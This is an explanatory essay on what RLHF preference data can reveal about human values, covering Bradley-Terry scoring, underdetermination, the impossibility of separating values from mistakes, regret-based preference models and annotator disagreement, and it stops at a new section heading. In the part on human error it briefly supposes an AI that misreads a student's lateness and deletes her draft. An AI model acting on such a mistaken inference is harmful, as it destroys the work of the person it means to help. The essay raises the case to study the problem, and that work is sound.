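# What human disagreement, corrections, reasons and regret reveal about values

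## What would it mean for human feedback to carry information about values?

Human feedback means the judgments people give on an AI system's output, which developers collect to train or evaluate the system. These systems are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, after which it can imitate almost any writing in that text, including writing that is false or abusive. Developers then train it to give replies that people judge to be better. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and one hope behind it is that the model will also learn human values. A person's values, in this sense, are psychological facts about what the person cares about and how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Developers never observe those facts directly, so they have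 to infer them from which pieces of text people prefer.

### How choices become scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, human annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, where several annotators have ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for example by majority rule. Third, the developers use the result to train a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with a numerical reward, so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, starts from the same judgments but doesn't use a separate reward model.

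The ranking is usually a preference comparison, in which an annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The main reason for this format, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A pick shows only that the annotator judged one reply better than the other, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better the winner is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Companies still pay people for this work. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Developers have not disclosed how much of the comparison data behind the latest models comes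 from people rather than from other AI models.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two connect. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every reply has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

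If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives about a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on score differences and cautions that the model does not imply that human values are literally single numbers.

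Only differences between scores enter the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 fit as well as 2 and 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, also show that when people do not choose as the formula assumes, training returns the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, on average over the pairs in the data. Suppose people prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 73 to 27. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the replies the same score, which would imply that people were indifferent when they had clear preferences.

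### What a single choice rules out

The Bradley-Terry model is one response model, an assumption about how a person's values produce the response that someone else observes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses another, which treats many kinds of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, including options that nobody listed for the person. Without some response model, we can't infer anything about a person's values from a click on the left-hand reply, because anything might have caused the click.

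Given a response model, each observation becomes a constraint. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the reward functions that satisfy the constraint the feasible set. For values, this set contains every value function (every way of assigning worth to outcomes) compatible with the data. Data carry information about values when, under a stated response model, they remove value functions from this set or, if the model allows for chance, make some of them less probable.

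Suppose an annotator compares two replies that a chatbot might give to a seriously ill person who has asked about their outlook. Each reply has a score for frankness, $f$, and a score for detail, $d$. Reply A is frank and detailed, $(1,1)$, and reply B is neither, $(0,0)$. A reply is worth $w_f f + w_d d$ to the annotator, where the weights $w_f$ and $w_d$ are the values that the developers want to learn. A is therefore worth $w_f + w_d$ and B is worth 0. If the annotator always picks the reply with the higher worth, choosing A shows only that $w_f + w_d > 0$, which rules out only the pairs of weights that sum to zero or less.

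Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this geometry for any number of features, with each choice confining the weights to one side of a plane through the origin. Here the choice of A rules out half of all possible directions for the weights. Half of the remaining directions give positive weight to both features. A quarter combine a liking for detail with a weaker dislike of frankness, and the last quarter combine a liking for frankness with a weaker dislike of detail. A learner could average over the remaining directions and guess that the two features matter equally. That guess might be right, but *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that an average can match the true weights perfectly after a single choice while the learner is still highly uncertain.

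The uncertainty matters once other replies come into play. Let C be frank but brief, $(1,0)$, and D detailed but evasive, $(0,1)$.

| What the annotator cares about | $(w_f, w_d)$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frankness only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Detail only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frankness, and dislikes detail | (2, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
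| Detail, and dislikes frankness | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

All five candidates explain the choice of A, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the ill person should get A, C or D. This is underdetermination, which means the feasible set contains values that call for different actions.

Repeating the comparison narrows the possible weights but does not identify them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a long run of choices between A and B would establish how often the annotator picks A. A frequency of 73% implies $w_f + w_d = 1$, which narrows the possible weights from the half-plane allowed by the inequality to a line. Every row of the table lies on that line. More varied comparisons would help, though Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that for several popular kinds of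 data, more than one reward function often fits equally well even when the data are infinite. The example also shows that the same clicks can support different conclusions under different response models, an effect that *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studies directly.

Some underdetermination is harmless. Scores of 102 and 101 lead to the same choices as scores of 2 and 1, and a developer who only has to choose between A and B can ignore the differences between the rows of the table. Lazzati and Metelli therefore measure underdetermination by how much harm it could do in a particular use. They take the action that does best in the worst case and calculate how badly it could turn out under any surviving candidate. A developer who must send either C or D loses 3 points by choosing wrongly if either of the last two rows is true.

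Training still has to produce a single reward model, and where the comparisons don't determine how it scores answers, other influences do, including the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which reward models scored every word in their vocabulary as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's language model Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while another from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on Meta's Llama, favoured "Freedom". The paper also describes new reward models trained from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest early in training and then narrowed. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward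 models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two with that much data.

We would expect that pattern if comparisons rule out some candidates and the starting model determines the choice among the rest. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not map the feasible set and the two reward models may also have differed in how well they fitted the comparisons. Still, the pattern makes it hard to treat a reward model's scores as a record only of what annotators value.

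### Four gaps between a choice and a value

If the annotator picks A over B, we still don't know which feature mattered, because A was both franker and more detailed. Better comparisons can help. If the annotator picks C over D, then $w_f$ exceeds $w_d$. Shi and Knox construct hypothetical pairs for this purpose, each meant to halve the remaining region of possible weights, and the number of questions they need grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But their method starts from a list of measurable features and assumes that worth is a weighted sum of them. Such a list is hard to come by for open-ended conversation. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert counts helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model compresses into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the framing of the comparison.

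The annotator might also have chosen differently on another day, in which case the pick may be noise. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Across 683 pairs of closely similar items that the same person had rated, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136, or about 20%. Ratings may also vary because a person has conflicting preferences. Another annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, and the same reader could fairly see that answer as balanced or as evasive. A standard Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as random variation around a fixed score, although the first annotator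 may have had no preference about the greeting and the second may have had two about the answer.

Even a stable choice can be a mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. The annotator could likewise have picked A because its details looked accurate when they were wrong. Prior knowledge helps, such as knowing that Ben hates anchovies, but an impossibility theorem implies that choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes. Knowing what someone believed also doesn't settle how an AI system should respond. De Font-Reaulx considers a person who values smoking only because they falsely think that it barely affects their health. Watching them for longer will not show whether the system should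 help them smoke or serve what they would want if they knew better.

Designers also have to decide whose judgment should count. The annotator who picked A may be healthy, and a patient might have picked B. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and how designers should handle such a conflict depends on the role. If annotators merely extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, the designers can overrule anyone who departs from it. If annotators supply evidence of what a community thinks, a dissenting answer is part of what the designers set out to measure. If a representative group of annotators has authority to decide how the system behaves, the designers need a fair procedure, perhaps a majority vote, and should give the result some deference even when they disagree with it. A similar conflict can arise within one person, who may pick A today and next week wish they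 had picked B.

The gaps about features and stability mainly concern what people prefer, and better data could in principle narrow both. Dealing with mistakes and conflicting judgments also requires a normative assumption about which responses should count as expressing a person's values, which the data cannot provide. The two groups overlap a little, because a developer who discards a wavering judgment as noise has already decided that it does not count.

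Four kinds of feedback besides choices between two AI outputs might rule out candidates that those choices alone cannot. Disagreement between annotators over the same pair may show that the weights differ from person to person. A correction, which is a change that someone makes to an output or to a system's behaviour, points to something the person would rather have had. In a rationale, a stated reason for a particular judgment, a person can name the feature that mattered. A retrospective judgment, a person's later assessment of their own earlier choice, may show that they no longer stand by it. Each kind needs its own response model, because people do not edit, explain and regret in the same way that they choose between two outputs. These models also have to be right, because combining feedback means keeping only the candidates that satisfy every constraint, and one false assumption can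 rule out the person's actual values.

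## Why can choices alone not separate values from mistakes?

Every response model has to specify how well people choose, and their choices alone don't reveal that. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most of us would say the student misjudged the time, but a student who wanted to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it could have behaved in the same way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes.

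### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation. All the person's skill, bias and error belong to the planner, so it is a kind of response model. If $\pi$ is the person's actual policy, a planner and a reward function explain it when

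$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows only $\pi$ cannot work out the planner and reward function behind it, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot work out the numbers. Any reward function fits $\pi$ perfectly when paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so behaviour never rules out a reward function. More observation would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never came up.

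The rest of the argument uses three pairs of this artificial kind, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. Suppose the annotator who compares replies to an ill person picks reply A, which is frank and detailed, over B, which is neither, and picks C, which is frank and brief, over D, which is detailed but evasive. The table lists an ordinary explanation of these choices first, then the degenerate ones.

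| How the annotator chooses | What the annotator values | What would serve the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better reply, with some errors | Frankness, and perhaps detail | Frank replies |
| Makes these picks whatever they value | Nothing | Any reply |
| Always picks the best option | Making exactly these picks | The same picks again |
| Always picks the worst option | Avoiding exactly these picks | The opposite picks |

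The perfect chooser in the third row has a reward function that equals 1 for whatever the person does in a given situation and 0 for everything else. The last row reverses the sign of that reward function and uses a planner that minimizes reward instead of maximizing it.

Hedging between such explanations would help a system little. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the system does, some reward function in the feasible set makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

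### Why the simplest explanation does not win

The explanation in the last row of the table is far-fetched. Scientists often reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor, and it seems natural to do the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

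If a planner and reward function explain the behaviour $\pi$, then running the planner on the reward function produces $\pi$. A program that specifies the pair therefore needs only a little more code to produce $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The degenerate pairs need only $\pi$ and a few more lines, such as "output $\pi$ and ignore the reward", so they are close to the simplest possible pairs.

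Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't separate the person's true values from their exact opposite. If the true planner and reward function explain the behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the description. In the annotator's case, the reversed pair describes someone who hates frankness but whose mistakes lead them to choose exactly as someone who loves it would.

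The true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy $\pi$ includes the prices people would pay, but not how much of each price is error. People's judgments about such errors also vary between cultures and even within one person, which suggests that identifying the errors requires information that $\pi$ does not contain.

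The results about the degenerate and reversed pairs require a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Someone could invent a language that encodes the true pair as "0" and everything else as a very long string, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language that excludes it. The claim that the true pair is complex is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments, including that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for separating values from errors. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the conjecture. If it were false, the true pair and its reversed twin would both be close to the minimum complexity, like the degenerate pairs.

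Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Penalising slow programs still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring a simple reward function favours the pair in which the person values nothing, and requiring a simple planner favours the pair in which the person chooses perfectly. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but mixtures of them could still qualify.

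Evidence from inside a person's head might separate values from mistakes better than choices do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that his hand is stronger. She would call in either case, even though the goals are opposites. An observer could tell the goals apart by following the steps of her reasoning, if they knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob. Asking her is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and whether verbal reports escape the theorem is a separate question.

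### What extra assumptions buy

The usual approach is to assume that people are close to rational. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that annotators are more likely to pick the better reply. This rules out the annotator who always picks the worst option and the one who would make the same picks whatever they valued. It does not rule out the perfectly rational annotator who values making exactly these picks. To rule that annotator out, developers must also restrict what people can value, for example to features of the replies such as frankness and detail.

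Even then, choices may not be enough to identify what someone values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, considers choices that depend on rewards, beliefs about what will happen, and how heavily people discount the future. Behaviour alone does not identify all three. Suppose an economist knows the beliefs and the discounting, and observes how often someone takes each of 4 actions in each of 10 situations. There are 40 unknown rewards but only 30 independent frequencies, because the frequencies in each situation must add to 1. The economist needs 10 more restrictions on the rewards, one for each situation.

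What choices reveal about values also depends on how rational we assume people are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well. If we assume only that their average shortfall from the best choices disappears in the long run, their behaviour shows which action they prefer in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the others. A stronger assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. This gives guarantees about the whole reward function, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a strange requirement for a model of people who make mistakes.

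The main drawback of assuming that people are nearly rational is that the learner can mistake a systematic error for a value. A more elaborate model of human error can fail in the same way if it describes the wrong error. Shah and colleagues point out that if we explained the student's lateness by an excessive love of short-term rewards, we might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

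Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's errors from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator searching small grids for rewarding squares. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged risks, and half of them also made random errors. The learner was given 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, it was also given the goals for 7,000 of them, used those to train a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, and then inferred the goals in the other 1,000. In another version, it was given none of the goals, so it started with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted the network and the inferred goals together. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

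| What the learner assumed or knew | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Goals known in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| No known goals, planner starts near optimal | 86.4% |
| No known goals, planner starts anywhere | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Data from thousands of tasks were almost useless unless the learner was given some of the goals or assumed the demonstrator was competent.

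Learning the errors also had a drawback, because the neural networks could only approximate planning. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact calculation, the share for an optimal demonstrator rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. They concluded that the approximation did more harm than the flexibility did good. This fits the results for demonstrators that made no random errors. But for one whose only fault was random error, the exact calculation modeled the demonstrator wrongly and recovered only 8.7%, while the learned planner recovered 91.4%.

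Known goals are also hard to find outside a simulation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. The rules of the game supply this goal, and knowing it makes it easier to infer what the server believes. A developer has no comparable rules for working out what an ill person wants to hear about their outlook. The method also requires people to make the same errors in the tasks with known goals as in the others, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

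Armstrong and Mindermann propose stating normative assumptions openly. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, so the assumption that people are nearly rational is one of them. They argue that humans must already share some of these assumptions, because people routinely judge one another to be irrational and often agree. The assumptions could narrow the feasible set a great deal, but behaviour cannot confirm them, and people share them only in part. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1974 in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

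### How wrong can the assumption be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred values become less accurate as the model gets worse. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when a person differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation. The squared error can be more than half of the largest possible. But the proof uses a contrived person, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that are in the data.

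The encouraging result excludes such people by requiring behaviour to change smoothly with values. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still must not reverse the effect. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the human model}$$

where the model's error is the divergence between its predicted choice probabilities and the person's real ones, and $c$ is larger when choices depend more sharply on values. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, though many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. They also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model were correct, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Their bound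 is therefore useful only after someone has chosen a roughly correct account of human error.

Some mistakes in the model are worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback looks to the robot like the worst possible response for someone with their actual values, so the robot's estimate of those values shifts strongly towards the opposite.

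Human errors can even be informative to a learner that understands them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards they value more, so their behavior doesn't show which one that is. An overly optimistic person risks falling in to reach the reward they value more, so a learner who knows about the optimism can tell which one they prefer.

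### Two readings of the same comparison

Real data show the same difficulty when people compare stretches of behaviour instead of single replies. Developers who train robots or game-playing agents often show annotators two short clips and ask which is better. The usual response model adds up the rewards in each clip and uses the sum, $\Sigma$, as the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2$. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best that the agent could have done. Let $V^*$ be the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given position. When actions have certain outcomes, the shortfall is

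$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\Sigma + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

and people tend to prefer the clip with less of it:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}}$$

"Regret" here is a quantity that a computer calculates, unlike the feeling someone may have after a bad choice.

Suppose each step earns a reward of −1 and both clips begin five steps from a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first agent ends three steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance, which seems closer to what most people would say.

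The two models also differ in what unlimited comparisons could reveal. If people really choose by regret, and the data include every possible pair of clips infinitely often, then any reward function that fits the data as well as possible has the same best actions as the true one. The proof of this identifiability theorem uses the fact that clips containing only best actions have zero regret, while all others have more. These clips therefore rank highest, which shows which actions are best in each position.

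Summed reward lacks this guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points and a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. Someone who compares outcomes by summed reward, without error, prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best plan. If each step towards a goal earns 1 point instead of losing 1, the best plan is to never reach the goal.

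Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because the theorem only shows what choices would reveal if people chose by regret, which includes being able to recognise the best available behaviour. The researchers could study whether people do this only because they told participants what to value. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid where roads cost money, coins earned it, reaching the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

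They scored each model by its average penalty on people's choices, where lower is better. Guessing at random scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. The last two scores correspond roughly to giving the observed choice a probability of 54% and 57%, so regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Regret had a clearer advantage when reward functions were learned from small portions of the data, where it led to near-optimal driving more often than summed reward did. With at least a tenth of the data, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

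Using the wrong one of these models is less damaging than it sounds. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when people choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by summed reward. Training then gives each action a score that approximates its negative regret, which the developer mistakes for a reward. If the scores are exact, the best action in every position scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises its total score still behaves optimally.

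However, if errors in the scores give a positive total to a route that leads back to its starting point, the agent will repeat that route forever. If they give every such route a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should continue. Compared with always taking the highest-scoring action, treating the scores as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and 73 of those changes were in the predicted direction.

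The distinction has mattered little for chatbots so far, because their usual training treats a whole reply as one step and ignores what follows. Knox and colleagues observe that both models then lead to the same calculation and differ only in whether the score means how good a reply is or how far it falls short of the best one. The choice of model would affect the result if developers learned rewards for whole conversations or long tasks.

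### Making people fit the model

The regret model may not be right either, since it assumes that people judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that people judge actions by how they expect the agent to behave. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. An annotator who trusts the car prefers the cliff road, and one who doubts its steering prefers the inland road, though both care equally about speed and safety. A developer who ignored their beliefs about the car could wrongly conclude that the second annotator dislikes short roads. In a study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly shifted their preferences.

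Developers could try to get people to follow a chosen preference model instead of looking for the one people already follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery task. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, they displayed either the summed reward or the regret next to each clip. Choices moved towards the model that used the displayed quantity. This works only if the developer already knows the rewards, so the researchers also trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with 10 people per group. In the same task, each kind of training shifted choices towards the corresponding model. Only the training in summed reward carried over to a new task with different rewards. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new task was too tiring.

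Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of which path they preferred moved their choices significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the task with random outcomes, a question meant to move choices towards a third model moved them towards regret instead. These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, so the results are weak evidence about how other people would respond.

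Still, participants' choices changed while the rewards they had learned stayed the same. A developer who saw only the choices could have mistaken the effect of the training or the wording for a difference in values. Training people to choose the way a model assumes reduces that risk if it works, but that is much harder to check with real annotators, because nobody knows their true rewards. The delivery experiments also could not test whether such training changes what people care about, because the researchers had assigned the values.

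Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of choices under different response models, because each set can provide information that another lacks. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it if we compare summed reward, but buying the ticket was a bad decision if we judge by regret. Someone who knew both facts would know more about what a person values than they could learn from either set of choices alone.

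## Can the data show whether disagreement is noise, indecision or a difference between people?

Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to the seriously ill person, one frank but brief and the other detailed but evasive, and split 50 to 50. They might form two camps with opposite values. They might all waver, favouring different replies on different days. Or they might have no preference and have picked a reply only because the form required it. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, perhaps by adapting the reply to the reader in the first, averaging out the noise in the second and asking a better question in the third. But if the dataset holds one forced choice from each unnamed annotator, all three look the same. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and work out which extra questions would tell the cases apart.

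### Three quantities behind one split

Score a choice of the frank reply as +1, a choice of the evasive reply as −1, and a "neither" response as 0. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and replies that the annotator cannot compare. Now imagine that an annotator could answer the same question over and over, and call her average score $m$. Someone who always picks the frank reply has $m = 1$, and someone who picks it three times out of four has $m = 0.5$. Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities for each question:

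$$\mu = \text{average of } m, \qquad \tau = \text{variance of } m \text{ between people}, \qquad \alpha = \text{share of "neither" responses}$$

$\mu$ is the average direction of preference, and $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement. If everyone has the same $m$, $\tau$ is 0, however much they waver. $\tau$ reaches its maximum of 1 when half the annotators always pick one reply and half always pick the other.

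In the model, an annotator whose response is "neither" flips a fair coin when the form allows only two answers. The share of annotators who pick the frank reply is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which depends on $\mu$ but not on $\tau$ or $\alpha$. A 50/50 split therefore shows that $\mu = 0$, but it is consistent with at least three very different possibilities.

| What the annotators are like | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Forced choice | Same annotator asked twice | With an option to abstain |
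|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waver | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | Changes her answer half the time | Nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50/50 | Never changes her answer | Nobody abstains |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50/50 | Changes her answer half the time | Everybody abstains |

Mixtures of the three fit as well. The feasible set for a given $\mu$ contains every pair of non-negative values with

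$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

A lopsided result allows a narrower range of explanations. If 90% pick the frank reply, then $\mu = 0.8$, so persistent disagreement can be at most 0.36 and at most 20% of responses can be hidden "neither" answers. But recruiting more annotators does not narrow that range further. If two explanations produce the same forced choices, any test that uses those choices to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

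### What a repeated question and an abstain button add

Asking the same annotators twice recovers $\tau$. If an annotator's two answers are independent, their product averages $m^2$, and the average of $m^2$ over all annotators is $\mu^2 + \tau$. For answers from two different annotators, the product averages only $\mu^2$. Since the product is 1 when two answers agree and −1 when they differ, these averages translate directly into rates of disagreement:

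$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose two different annotators disagree 40% of the time, and an annotator disagrees with herself 15% of the time. The gap is 0.25, and persistent disagreement is twice that, or 0.5. The 40% also implies that $\mu^2 = 0.2$, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. These figures don't show how many people had no preference. Someone who chooses by flipping a coin contradicts herself half the time, so if 30% of people had no preference and chose this way, they would account for all of the 15%. The true share could be anything from 0 to 30%.

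Two populations at the ends of this range would give the developer the same results. In one, nobody is undecided: 77% of annotators pick the frank reply 92% of the time, and the other 23% pick it 8% of the time. In the other, 57% always pick the frank reply, 13% always pick the evasive one, and 30% have no preference. An abstain button would distinguish them, because nobody in the first population would press it and 30% of the second would. But the button alone cannot distinguish firm camps from people who waver, so the developer needs both the button and repeated questions to the same people.

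These quantities are specific to each question, and measuring them precisely takes many answers. Suppose a developer has set thresholds for when to personalise and when to ask again, and the true values lie at least 0.1 from them. To guarantee the right decision on one question with 95% confidence, Saravanan and colleagues' formula requires about 61,000 forced choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with the abstain button. The formula is conservative, and in their simulations the combined method decided reliably with 512 forced choices and at most 64 answers of each of the other two kinds. Forced choices alone did little better than guessing. The simulated data came from the model itself, so the simulations test the mathematics but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

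A small experiment suggests that people often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Under Saravanan and colleagues' model, different people can disagree at most half the time, so 32% self-disagreement would limit average persistent disagreement to 0.36. That limit is rough because there were only ten participants and they could also answer "about the same". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward models only on pairs where a participant had called one reply much better, because slight preferences were so inconsistent.

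### When the repeats mislead

The repeat method depends most on the assumption that, for any given annotator, the two answers are independent. Memory can violate this assumption. Suppose everyone picks at random, so true persistent disagreement is 0, but half the annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. Self-disagreement falls from 50% to 25%, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.5, the same as in the worked case. A longer wait makes people less likely to remember but gives them more time to change their minds, and if they do, a real difference between people will look smaller than it was.

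Self-disagreement isn't always noise, either, and the repeat method cannot tell an annotator with conflicting preferences from one who clicks carelessly.

The assumption that undecided annotators choose as if by flipping a fair coin also matters. Suppose 30% of annotators have no preference and the rest are evenly divided. If everyone who is undecided clicks the reply on the left, that reply wins 65 to 35. Shuffling the positions would average out this bias, but not a tendency for undecided annotators to pick the longer reply. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the size of such a bias is unknown, you can't tell from forced choices even which reply people prefer on average.

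An abstain button lets people who have no preference say so instead of choosing a reply at random. But if some people press it to save effort, the developer will overestimate indecision. A single button also mixes people who find the replies equally good with people who cannot compare them, so separating those groups takes two buttons.

### What pooling does to disagreement

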